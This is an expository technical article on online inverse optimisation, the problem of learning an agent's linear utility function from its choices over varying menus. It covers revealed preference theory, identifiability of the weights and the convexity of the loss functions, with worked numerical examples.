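# Learning an agent's utility function online from its choices

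## The learning problem and its background

Researchers in machine learning, operations research and economics study how to learn an agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores options, from its choices. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, faces a series of menus and chooses the option it likes best from each. An algorithm, called the learner, observes every menu and choice but never the utility function. Its task is to recommend options that the agent would rate as highly as its own choices. In the online setting, the choices arrive one at a time and the learner must make a recommendation at every step, with no separate training period. Researchers call the problem online inverse optimisation, contextual recommendation or learning from revealed preferences, depending on their field.

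In *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021) motivate the problem with a streaming platform that suggests videos and tracks which ones a user watches. In *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020) aim to transfer an experienced human planner's judgement to decision-support software.

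### One round of the problem

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, introduce the problem with the example of a hospital resident watching an attending physician choose treatments. For each patient, the attending chooses among a few possible interventions, weighing effectiveness against side effects and speed of recovery against cost, but seldom explains how. The resident sees only which intervention the attending picked. Over many patients, the resident should learn to propose interventions that are as good as the attending's, by the attending's standard.

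Mathematically, each option is a vector x of d numerical features. The agent's criterion is the utility vector w*, which holds a weight for each feature. The agent values an option at the inner product w*·x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Round t then runs as follows.

1. A menu X_t appears, and the learner sees every option on it with its features.
2. The learner recommends one of these options, x̂_t.
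3. The agent chooses x_t, an option with the highest value of w*·x on the menu, and the learner sees the choice.
4. The learner revises its estimate of the utility vector from w_t to w_{t+1}.

This repeats for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In step 2, most learners recommend the best option under w_t. Gupta and colleagues call a learner proper if it works this way and fixes w_t before it sees the menu. An improper learner may pick x̂_t by any rule that uses the menu and the past rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) allows the menu to be any non-empty, closed and bounded set, such as all the production plans a factory could carry out.

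The learner sees the whole menu, including the options that the agent passed over. Bärmann and colleagues also assume that it can find the best option on any menu for any weights, using a routine they call a linear optimisation oracle. For a menu of routes across a city, an ordinary shortest-path program could serve as this oracle. They further give the learner a bounded set that contains w*. This is a weak assumption, because doubling every weight changes no choice. The learner cannot recover weights that never affect a choice, which is one reason that *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives for judging a learner by its recommendations rather than by its distance from w*.

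The learner never observes the utility w*·x of any option, so it never learns the shortfall w*·(x_t − x̂_t), the utility lost in a round by following the recommendation instead of the agent's choice. It may not even be able to determine whether it made a mistake. Dewasurendra (2026) stresses in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* that when several options on a menu are equally good, the learner observes only one correct answer and cannot determine whether its own answer, if different, was also correct.

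This feedback distinguishes the problem from related ones. In a bandit problem, the standard model of learning by trial and error, the learner sees only the payoff of its own action. Here it sees a best action but no payoff, which Bärmann and colleagues consider stronger feedback. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) describes contextual search, in which the learner guesses the value of a hidden linear function along a direction it knows in advance, then learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. A learner that recommends actions generally doesn't know the direction in advance, because which two options the feedback compares depends on what the agent then chooses.

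Take an agent with two features to weigh and the utility vector w* = (0.6, 0.8), who faces three menus of two options each.

| Round | Menu X_t | Values under w* (hidden from the learner) | Agent's choice x_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.60 and 0.80 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) | 0.62 and 0.66 | (0.3, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.5) | 0.60 and 0.52 | (1, 0) |

In round 2, for instance, the first option is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.62 and the second is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. A learner that recommended the rejected option in all three rounds would lose 0.20, 0.04 and 0.08, but it would get the same feedback each time, namely that the agent took the other option. The learner has to estimate the rate at which the agent trades one feature for the other. Knowing that the agent cares more about the second feature is not enough, because in round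 3 the agent takes an option that has none of it.

### What the model assumes

The basic assumption is that the agent maximises utility, meaning that it scores options by a stable rule and always chooses one with the highest score. Real people sometimes choose worse options, and much of the later theory deals with such choices. Perfect maximisation is still the natural place to start, because every choice then gives reliable information about w*.

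The agent is also non-strategic, meaning that it picks its best option each round and does not adjust its choices to influence what the learner infers. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan consider this assumption natural when the agent gains from being understood, like a viewer who wants better suggestions. The assumption is a poor fit for a shopper who knows that a seller will use today's purchases to set tomorrow's prices, because she has a reason to pass up something she wants.

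Researchers assume almost nothing about the menus, by contrast. In the protocol of Gupta and colleagues, an adversary may choose each menu after seeing everything that has happened so far. A guarantee that holds for the worst sequence of menus also holds for menus that change with the seasons or depend on what the learner recommended last week. A statistical guarantee for independent random draws covers neither case. The adversary's one constraint is that the agent must choose the best option under the same w* every time. If a proper learner makes a mistake that loses utility, the agent's choice therefore supplies a pair of options that w* ranks strictly one way and w_t does not, which shows the learner in which direction its estimate was off. Learning from adversarial menus is possible only because mistakes that lose utility also provide this information.

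Authors use the phrase "changing environment" in two ways. Usually they mean that the menus change, because prices, budgets or the available options vary from round to round, while w* stays fixed. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan use it this way. The phrase can also mean that tastes change. Bärmann and colleagues extend their method to objectives that shift over time, and Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) has a chapter on tracking a utility function that evolves. When tastes are fixed, varied menus help the learner because each one can test the estimate in a new way. Past choices also remain valid evidence, whereas they can mislead the learner if tastes change.

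### Revealed preference: fitting past choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of inferring preferences from choices in 1938. If a consumer buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals that she prefers x to y, and under Samuelson's weak axiom she must never reveal the opposite. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this restriction from pairs of bundles to cycles of any length. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that both men assumed an observer could see the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat instead worked with a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone has in practice. Hal Varian gave a clearer account with complete proofs in 1982 and gave Afriat's condition its now standard name, the generalised axiom of revealed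 preference (GARP).

Afriat's theorem concerns T observations, each made up of a price vector p_t and the bundle x_t that the consumer bought. The menu in each case is the set of bundles that she could afford. Bundle x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if x_s would have cost no more than x_t at the prices p_t, and strictly revealed preferred if x_s would have cost less. GARP forbids any chain of these relations that runs from one bundle through others and back to the start with at least one strict link. Afriat proved that the following statements are equivalent:

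- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function explains every purchase, under which the consumer can always find a slightly different bundle that she likes better.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains every purchase.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of observations s and t.

The clause about a slightly better bundle rules out the trivial answer of a constant utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) observe in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that such a function explains any data, since a consumer who is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

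In the inequalities of the last statement, u_t can be read as the utility of the bundle x_t, and λ_t as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. A computer can find suitable values for these numbers by linear programming, or check GARP directly in time cubic in the number of observations. Given these numbers, U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)] is a utility function that explains all the data.

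Suppose a shopper buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2), and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time she spends 4, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles, so GARP holds. Had she bought each bundle at the other's prices, she would have spent 5 each time while the other bundle cost only 4. Each purchase would then reveal a strict preference for the bundle she bought, and no increasing utility function could explain both.

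For the consistent shopper, u_1 = u_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 satisfy the inequalities. Afriat's formula then gives the utility function min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 4, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. The product ab explains the same two purchases equally well, but it can predict a very different next purchase. At prices (1, 3) and a budget of 6, a shopper who maximises ab buys (3, 1), while one who maximises Afriat's function buys (6, 0).

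Economists knew of this weakness. In *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, Blundell (2005) addressed the complaint that revealed preference conditions give no precise predictions when the data satisfy them and do little to describe changing tastes when the data violate them. He argued that newer methods had met both objections, partly by putting tight bounds on demand responses.

### From fitting to predicting

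In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra treated this as a problem of statistical learning. Prices and budgets come from an unknown probability distribution, and the learner uses a sample of purchases to predict what the agent will buy at new draws. As Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) recount in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, the class of all monotone utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension (a measure of how many arbitrary patterns a class of functions can fit), so no finite number of observations supports useful predictions for every distribution. Beigman and Vohra could make useful prediction possible only by adding a condition that bounds jumps in demand.

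Zadimoghaddam and Roth instead narrowed the class to utilities that are linear in d divisible goods. An agent with such a utility buys goods in decreasing order of value per unit of price until the budget runs out. So if she buys more of good i than of good j, the ratio of her weights, w_i/w_j, must be at least the price ratio p_i/p_j. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on this ratio for every pair of goods, tightens the bounds with each purchase, and predicts using any weights that satisfy all the bounds. On the order of d² ln(d²/δ)/δ observations are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm predicts a bundle as good as the agent's on all but a fraction δ of new occasions.

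In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) cut the requirement to roughly d/ε observations for an error rate of ε. They treated forecasting a purchase as a classification problem in which each possible bundle is a label, with a score that depends linearly on d unknown weights. A support vector machine can then learn the weights by looking for those that separate right labels from wrong ones by the widest margin. They also proved a lower bound of almost the same size, which left little room for improvement for linear utilities. The approach tolerates an agent who sometimes departs from the linear model. If the learner can set prices and budgets itself, it can recover a linear utility exactly with on the order of nd queries, where n is the number of bits needed to write down each weight.

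These results leave out much of what a recommender faces. The sample bounds assume that menus are drawn independently from one distribution, and the query bounds require a learner that can choose the menus. The sample bounds also count only how often the prediction is wrong, so a near miss counts as much as a serious mistake. In the online problem, the menus may come in any order, and each mistake is measured by how much utility the agent would lose from it.

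### Inverse optimisation and the online version

Operations researchers came to the online problem through inverse optimisation, which starts from a decision and looks for an objective that makes it best. Burton and Toint did this for shortest paths in 1992, where the unknowns are the costs of the links in a network, and Ahuja and Orlin did it for linear programming in general in 2001. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan note that the agent's problem stayed fixed in these early studies, which limits what an observer can learn about decisions under other conditions. Around 2011 researchers began to fit a single objective to many decisions made in varying circumstances, usually with all the data available at the start.

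Bärmann and colleagues took the problem to the online setting in a 2017 conference paper, and published the full version in 2020. They point out that nearly all earlier methods relied on duality or the optimality conditions of convex problems, so they could not generally handle yes-or-no decisions or other whole-number choices. Their method needs only the linear optimisation oracle. They treat learning as a game between a player who guesses an objective each round and an opponent who knows the true objective and may choose the observations that hurt the player most. Over T rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the total grows no faster than √T. In the autumn of 2026, Sakaue, and then Gupta and colleagues, limited the total shortfall over any number of rounds to a constant times √d. Sakaue's limit holds on average over the algorithm's random draws.

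Chen and Kılınç-Karzan generalized the online problem. In their forward problem, the agent sees an external signal, such as a set of prices, and picks the feasible action with the highest utility under parameters that only the agent knows. In the inverse problem, the learner looks for parameters whose predicted actions have low error under a chosen measure. Utility can be nonlinear in the action, as long as the unknown parameters enter as weights on known functions of the action, apart from terms that involve only the action or only the parameters. This form covers Cobb–Douglas and constant-elasticity utilities, including the product ab after a change of form. It excludes Leontief utility, under which goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

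## Describing the agent's choice problem and what choices can reveal

Before the first round, the learner's designer has to specify a feature map that turns each option into numbers, the set of options open to the agent in each round, a set of candidate utility vectors, and a linear optimisation oracle. Learning changes only the estimate w_t, so observing more choices won't correct a mistake in any of these four.

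### Utility functions that fit the model

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan describe the agent's utility in a form that is more general than a weighted sum of the raw quantities. For an agent that maximises, with an external signal u such as a list of prices, it is

U(x; w, u) = f₁(x; u) + f₂(w; u) + w·c(x).

The learner knows the functions f₁, f₂ and c, so only the weights w are unknown. The term f₁ is the part of the utility that the designer can write down in advance. The term f₂ does not involve x, so it adds the same amount to every option and never affects a choice. The feature map c converts an action into d numbers and can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

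| Utility | Usual form | Known part f₁ | Feature c_i(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Σ w_i x_i | 0 | x_i |
| Quadratic | w·x − ½ xᵀPx, with P known | −½ xᵀPx | x_i |
| CES, 0 < ρ ≤ 1 | (Σ w_i x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ) | 0 | x_i^ρ |
| CES, ρ < 0 | (Σ w_i x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ) | 0 | −x_i^ρ |
| Cobb–Douglas | Π x_i^(w_i) | 0 | log x_i |

The quadratic form adds diminishing returns. With one good, P = 2 and w = 6, the agent maximises 6x − x² and stops at 3 units even if more are free. In the constant-elasticity (CES) form, the exponent ρ governs how easily one good can replace another. An agent that maximises a function also maximises any increasing transformation of it, so the designer can drop the outer power 1/ρ. When ρ is negative, that power is a decreasing function, so the sign of the sum inside it must flip. The logarithm is also an increasing transformation, and it turns the Cobb–Douglas product into a sum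 without changing the agent's choices.

These transformations preserve the agent's ranking of options but change the size of the gaps between them, so a guarantee about the shortfall applies to log utility, for example, and not to the original product. The designer must also know ρ, because it is an exponent and not one of the weights being learned.

Leontief utility, min over i of x_i/a_i, where a_i is the amount of good i that goes into one unit of the finished product, does not fit Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's form. In that form, the difference in utility between two fixed bundles is a constant plus a weighted sum of the unknowns, so it cannot be zero over a whole region of their values and positive elsewhere. Under Leontief utility, the difference between the bundles (1, 1) and (1, 2) behaves in exactly this way. The extra unit of the second good adds nothing when a_1 ≥ a_2, because the first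 good is then the bottleneck, but it raises utility when a_2 > a_1. Leontief utility is not hard to learn by other means, though. Balcan and colleagues show that a single purchase is enough if the learner sets suitable prices and a small budget, because the agent buys the goods in exactly the proportions a_1 : a_2 : … : a_d.

If the designer does not know the shape of the utility function, Bärmann and colleagues suggest dividing a variable's range into intervals and giving each interval its own polynomial terms, with linear constraints on the weights so that the pieces join. They also allow the weights to depend on circumstances, since a doctor might weigh side effects more heavily for older patients. If the weights are a linear function of known circumstances, each product of a circumstance and a feature becomes a new feature, and the method works as before. Both extensions make the problem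 larger. With ten features and five circumstances, for example, there are 50 weights to learn.

A badly chosen feature map can prevent choices from carrying any useful information. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan construct an agent that picks a number x between −1 and 1 and has utility −x + w·c(x), where c(x) is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere. The true weight is 0, so the agent always picks −1. It would do the same under any weight below 1, so its choices cannot distinguish 0 from 0.9 or −3. Suppose the learner starts with the estimate 3, under which the agent would pick 0. One published method, which penalises the distance between the predicted and the actual choice, stays at 3 forever, because a small step leaves the prediction unchanged and the penalty for a large step outweighs the improvement in the prediction. A gradient method moves from 3 to 11/12 in four corrections and then stops, because its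 predictions are now right. Leaving out a feature that the agent cares about is a different problem that is common in models of people.

### The menu, the candidates and the oracle

The learner must be given the exact menu, because it treats every option the agent passed over as available. If a bakery has run out of a shopper's favourite loaf and the learner is not told, it will infer that she prefers the loaf she bought instead. The shape of the menu matters much less. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's experiments use a single budget limit, several resource limits at once, and a budget limit with goods that come only in whole units.

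Bärmann and colleagues briefly consider the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the objective but not the limits on the agent's resources. Their method would also work there if the learner could observe the agent's dual solution, which assigns a shadow price to each limit, but a record of choices does not contain those prices.

The candidate set fixes the scale of the weights and encodes any prior knowledge about them. It must also exclude the zero vector, which, like a constant utility function, is consistent with any choices. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, exclude it by requiring either that the weights have Euclidean length 1 or that they are non-negative and sum to 1. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* requires only that each estimate be non-zero.

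Non-negative weights that sum to 1 form a convex set, which is convenient for computation, but requiring them also assumes that the agent dislikes no feature. This assumption can rule out weights that the agent's choices allow. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the agent could have more of the second feature without giving up any of the first, but declines. This choice shows that w_2 is at most zero. If no weight can be negative, w_2 must be exactly zero, which leaves one candidate, whereas infinitely many remain under the length restriction.

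The oracle can compare every option when the list is short, but it needs an integer-programming solver when the agent buys whole units under a budget. If the utility has a known part f₁, the oracle has to maximise f₁ + w·c(x), which may be harder than the linear problem.

### What one choice reveals

For simplicity, let x now stand for the features of an option, and suppose the utility has no known part. If the agent picks x_t, then w*·(x_t − x) ≥ 0 for every other option x on the menu. Each inequality confines w* to a half-space, the set of all vectors on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The vectors that satisfy every inequality so far make up the consistent set.

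The agent with w* = (0.6, 0.8) made three choices in the earlier example. They give these constraints:

| Round | Chosen option minus rejected option | Constraint on the weights | Possible values of w_2/w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | w_2 ≥ w_1 | at least 1 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 w_2 ≥ 0.6 w_1 | at least 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.8 w_1 ≥ 0.5 w_2 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The true ratio is about 1.33. The last column applies only if w_1 is positive, which isn't established until round 3, since the vector (−1, 1) is still consistent with the first two choices. Rounds 2 and 3 narrow the range of the ratio most because the options were nearly equal in value to the agent, differing by 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.20 in round 1. When the values are close, the boundary of the half-space is close to w*.

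The learner can now predict some new choices but not others. If the agent is offered (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), it will take the second option, since it does so whenever the ratio exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the second option is (0, 0.7) instead, the threshold is about 1.43, which lies within the range of ratios still possible, so the learner can't predict the choice.

A menu with thousands of options gives thousands of inequalities, and the survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that listing them all is impractical in general. For menus defined by linear limits, Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, avoid this by using only the limits that bind at the agent's choice. If the menu consists of all x with a_i·x ≤ b_i, then w* must be a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors a_i whose limits hold with equality. For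 example, if a shopper spends her whole budget on the first of two goods, the binding limits are the budget and the rule that she cannot buy a negative amount of the second good. Together they give w_1/p_1 ≥ w_2/p_2, the same bound that Zadimoghaddam and Roth use.

Some purchases give equations instead of inequalities. In the market that Balcan and colleagues study, there is one divisible unit of each good. If a shopper with linear utility buys part of good i and part of good j, then w_i/w_j must equal p_i/p_j, which happens only at particular prices. Otherwise she would have moved money from one good to the other. With CES utility and ρ below 1, every purchase of partial amounts gives the equation w_i/w_j = (p_i/p_j)(x_i/x_j)^(1−ρ). For example, at equal prices and ρ = ½, a shopper who buys four times as much of good i as of good j must give good i twice the weight. Two purchases at suitable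 prices therefore reveal ρ and all the weights. Curvature makes each choice more informative because the quantities respond to small differences in the weights.

### What choices leave open

Doubling every weight does not change any of the agent's choices, because every inequality compares a weighted sum with zero. Choices can therefore show how the agent trades one feature against another, but not how strongly it cares overall.

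A known part f₁ looks like an exception. In the quadratic example, doubling w moves the agent from 3 units to 6. But the designer fixed the unit of utility by writing down P, and doubling P along with w would bring the agent back to 3. (In sequences of actions, adding a constant to the reward in every state also changes no behaviour.)

Narrow menus can leave much more than the scale of the utility vector undetermined. In an example from Bärmann and colleagues, the true vector is (0, 1) and every option on every menu has a first coordinate of zero. A learner with the estimate (0.99, 0.01) puts almost all the weight on a feature that the agent ignores, yet it recommends a best option in every round, so nothing in the data could correct the estimate. If a later menu contained (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner would choose the first, which is worth 0 to the agent, over the second, which is worth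 1.

The same authors saw a milder version in an experiment with 1,000 indivisible goods. The average shortfall fell below 0.01 within 1,000 rounds, while the distance between the estimated and true weights, summed over all goods, levelled off at about 0.1. Because both weight vectors summed to 1, this error was noticeable, but it had almost no effect on the recommendations. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) points out more generally that no data can separate objectives that lead to the same choices.

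Repeating a menu does not help identify the utility function if the agent chooses without error. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the set of vectors that make a given choice optimal depends only on the choice and the menu, so observing the same choice again does not shrink the set. One of their examples is a patient with hypertension who records her meals for months. If her records are noisy, averaging K of them estimates her intended diet with an error that shrinks like 1/√K, but it does not narrow the range of objectives that could explain that diet.

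Different menus can narrow the range, because the consistent set is the intersection of the sets from the individual menus. A new menu helps only if its constraints exclude something that was still possible. If round 2 of the example had come first, a learner that already knew w_1 was positive would have learned nothing from round 1.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that ties for the best option have probability zero when the menu is bounded by linear limits and the agent's weights come from a continuous distribution. A tie would require w* to be exactly perpendicular to the difference between two corners of the menu. When ties do occur, the rule for breaking them can reveal something about the weights. Balcan and colleagues assume that the shopper takes the cheapest of her best bundles, so if she can afford everything and still doesn't buy a good, its weight must be zero.

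The learner's estimate may give two options equal utility even when the agent prefers one of them. The vector (1, 1.2) is consistent with all three choices in the example, but it gives both options in round 2 a utility of 1.02, so a learner using it could recommend the wrong one. An estimate well inside the consistent set avoids such ties on menus the learner has already seen.

### Watching choices and choosing menus

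An online learner does not choose the menus. In the query model of Balcan and colleagues, the learner sets the prices and the budget, so it can design each query to learn something it does not yet know. To find w_2/w_1, it prices good 1 at 1 and good 2 at p, makes every other good prohibitively expensive, and sets the budget so low that the shopper buys only the good with more utility per unit of money. She buys good 2 if the ratio is greater than p and good 1 if it is smaller.

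Each purchase lets the learner halve the range of possible ratios. Suppose it knows that the ratio for w* = (0.6, 0.8) lies between 0 and 4. It tries prices of 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375, and the shopper buys good 1, good 2, good 1, good 2 and good 1, respectively. These five purchases narrow the range to between 1.25 and 1.375. If each weight is a fraction that takes n bits to write down, on the order of n purchases determine the ratio exactly, because a narrow enough range contains only one possible ratio.

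A learner with more control can test every weight at once. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that acts for a person across many tasks and can add a known reward to each feature. They design tasks in which the person's behaviour reveals the sign of each feature's weight plus its known reward. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each one to within about 0.001, however many there are. The known rewards also fix the scale, as f₁ does in the quadratic case.

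The number of features, d, matters much more when the learner cannot pick the tasks. Amin and colleagues count a mistake whenever the shortfall exceeds a tolerance ε. They prove that any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, and that theirs makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε).

Few learners have full control over their experiments. A seller can vary prices, but a hospital resident has to take the patients who arrive. Gupta and Zhang developed a method for cases in between, in which the learner chooses its next experiment from a permitted range. In computational tests on customer preferences and production planning, the method substantially reduced the number of samples needed.

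A passive learner also has an easier task in one respect, since it need not find w*. Amin and colleagues observe that when similar tasks recur, the learner gains little new information but already mostly knows how to behave. They prove that if their algorithm can no longer make a mistake on any possible task, its estimate must be within ε of the true weights. A learner that only has to do well on the menus it is given can do so with a much less accurate estimate.

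### Checking for undetermined weights

Anyone who plans to use an estimate on new kinds of menu needs to know which directions the old menus never tested. Amin and colleagues point out that if some non-zero vector v has the same product v·x with every option x on a menu, no choice from that menu depends on the component of w* along v. To look for such a vector, one can write the options' features as the columns of a matrix, subtract the average option from each column, and compute the singular values, which measure how much the options vary in each of d perpendicular directions. If the d-th largest is zero, at least one direction is untested.

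In Bärmann and colleagues' example, this check finds the direction (1, 0). If the features are the shares of a meal's calories from fat, protein and carbohydrate, which always add up to 100%, the check finds (1, 1, 1), which means that adding the same amount to all three weights does not change any choice.

When menus vary, the designer should subtract each menu's average from its options before combining the menus. The outdoor temperature, for example, may differ greatly between menus but be the same for every option within a menu. Subtracting one overall average would make temperature look well tested, although no choice has ever depended on it.

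Having no singular values close to zero shows only that the menus could have revealed the weights. To find out what the choices did reveal, the designer can compute the smallest and largest value of each weight in the consistent set. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the menus are short lists, this takes two linear programs per feature. In the running example, w_1 must lie between about 0.38 and 0.45, and its true value on that scale is 0.43. Repeating the calculation without the non-negativity assumption is also useful, because if a range widens sharply, it was narrow because of the assumption rather than the agent's choices. If no weight vector satisfies all the constraints, the agent sometimes chooses badly, the record of the menus is wrong, or the utility does not have the assumed form.

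A wide range matters only if it changes a recommendation. The designer can check this by comparing the recommendations of consistent vectors that lie far apart, using the menus the learner is likely to face. Vectors with ratios of 1.2 and 1.6 give the same recommendation for a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) but different ones for a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 0.7). The learner therefore needs to see more choices like the second before anyone relies on it for such menus.

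## Choosing how to measure the learner's error

A learner can recommend well even when its estimate is far from w*, and it can pick the wrong one of two nearly equal options even when its estimate is close. Whether either counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants from the learner. The designer also has to consider whether the learner can use a measure, since some measures depend on w*, which the learner doesn't know, and others don't show which way to adjust the estimate.

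### Five measures for a single round

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan compare four loss functions for an agent that minimises a cost. The table below restates them for an agent that maximises a linear utility, which reverses the signs. It also adds the distance to w*. x̂(w) is the option the learner would recommend under an estimate w, and x̂_t is the option it actually recommended under w_t. The last column gives each value in round 1 of the running example, where w* = (0.6, 0.8), the menu is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learner's estimate is (1, 0).

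| Measure | Formula for an estimate w | Can the learner compute it? | Convex in w? | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to w* | ‖w − w*‖ | No | Yes | 0.89 |
| Prediction loss | ‖x_t − x̂(w)‖² | Yes | Not in general | 2 |
| Suboptimality loss | w·(x̂(w) − x_t) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Estimate loss (the shortfall) | w*·(x_t − x̂(w)) | No | Not in general | 0.2 |
| Simple loss | (w − w*)·(x̂_t − x_t) | Only its gradient | Yes, it is linear | 1.2 |

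In this round the learner recommends (1, 0) and the agent takes (0, 1). The two options differ by 1 in each feature, so the prediction loss is 1² + 1² = 2. Under the learner's weights, its recommendation is worth 1 and the agent's choice 0, so the suboptimality loss is 1. Under the agent's weights, the two options are worth 0.6 and 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.2. The simple loss is (0.4, −0.8)·(1, −1) = 1.2, the sum of the suboptimality loss and the shortfall.

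Distance to w* measures how well the learner knows the agent's tastes. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) defines a related measure, the squared difference between an option's true and estimated value, and points out that an observer cannot evaluate it. Researchers can use such measures only in simulations, where they choose the true utility themselves.

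Prediction loss measures how far the learner's predicted action is from the agent's actual one. An electricity company that wants to forecast demand needs to know where a homeowner will set the air conditioner, even if she would be almost as happy with another setting. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) studies such a homeowner and argues for using squared distance as the loss. It shows that, with noisy records of a convex decision problem, minimising this loss leads to the best predictions the assumed form of utility function allows as the data grow. If that form is correct, the estimates can also converge on the true parameters. Two earlier methods that minimise more convenient losses can converge on the wrong ones.

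For recommendations, though, prediction loss can be misleading. In round 2 of the running example, a learner with the estimate (1, 0) recommends (0.9, 0.1) when the agent takes (0.3, 0.6). The prediction loss is 0.61, but the agent would lose only 0.04 by following the recommendation. Prediction loss also depends on the features' units. Recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres multiplies that feature's contribution by a million, but the agent's utility stays the same once the feature's weight is rescaled to match.

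The shortfall measures the utility lost under the agent's weights, while the suboptimality loss measures how much utility the agent seems to have lost by its choice under the learner's weights. The goal is to keep the shortfall small, but the learner can compute only the suboptimality loss.

### Which losses a learner can minimise

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A learner that moves downhill on a convex function therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours. The loss and slope at one estimate also give a lower limit on the loss at every other estimate, and standard proofs in online learning rely on this limit.

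Chen and Kılınç-Karzan show with a one-dimensional example that neither the shortfall nor prediction loss has to be convex. In maximisation form, the agent picks a number x between −1 and 1 to maximise its utility w*x, where w* = 1, so it picks 1. Any positive estimate of w* gives the correct prediction, and any negative estimate gives −1. At the estimates 1, −½ and −1, the shortfall is therefore 0, 2 and 2, and the prediction loss is 0, 4 and 4. If they were convex, their values at −½ would be at most 1.5 and 3, the heights of the straight lines joining their values at 1 and −1.

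Both losses are also flat on either side of zero, so a learner at −½ cannot tell the right sign from their slope. The suboptimality loss in the same example is |w| − w, which falls steadily from 2 at w = −1 to 0 at w = 0 and stays at 0 for positive estimates. A learner with a negative estimate can therefore follow its slope towards the right answer.

The same holds with any number of features. For a given menu and choice, the suboptimality loss is

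ℓ_t(w) = max over x in X_t of w·(x − x_t).

Each option x gives a function that is linear in w, and ℓ_t is convex because it is the maximum of these functions. At a mixture λv + (1 − λ)w of two estimates, each option's function is at most λℓ_t(v) + (1 − λ)ℓ_t(w), so their maximum is too.

The slope is just as simple. Where a convex function has corners, a subgradient takes the place of the gradient. It is any vector g for which ℓ_t(v) ≥ ℓ_t(w) + g·(v − w) at every v. Let x̂ be the best option under w. Since x̂ is one of the options on the menu,

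ℓ_t(v) ≥ v·(x̂ − x_t) = w·(x̂ − x_t) + (v − w)·(x̂ − x_t) = ℓ_t(w) + (x̂ − x_t)·(v − w).

So x̂ − x_t is a subgradient at w, and at the learner's current estimate it equals x̂_t − x_t. The learner can find it with only one call to the linear optimisation oracle. In round 1 the subgradient is (1, −1), and moving against it lowers the first weight and raises the second, which is the correction the estimate needs. If the utility has a known part f₁ and a feature map c, each option's function gains a constant term and the subgradient becomes c(x̂_t) − c(x_t).

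Bärmann and colleagues prove both facts for an agent that chooses optimally, but the argument above doesn't use that assumption. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, make this point by showing that the suboptimality loss belongs to the Fenchel–Young family, which also includes the squared and logistic losses. The suboptimality loss remains convex and non-negative for any choice on the menu, optimal or not.

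Prediction loss, by contrast, is hard to minimise even when all the data are available at once. Aswani and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. One of their algorithms searches over the possible parameter values and is practical for at most four or five parameters. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proposed the suboptimality loss partly to avoid this difficulty. They compare it to the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of classification errors.

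The suboptimality loss depends on the scale of the estimated weights, so halving every weight halves the loss without changing any recommendation. A falling loss is therefore evidence of learning only if the candidate set fixes that scale.

### How the losses fit together

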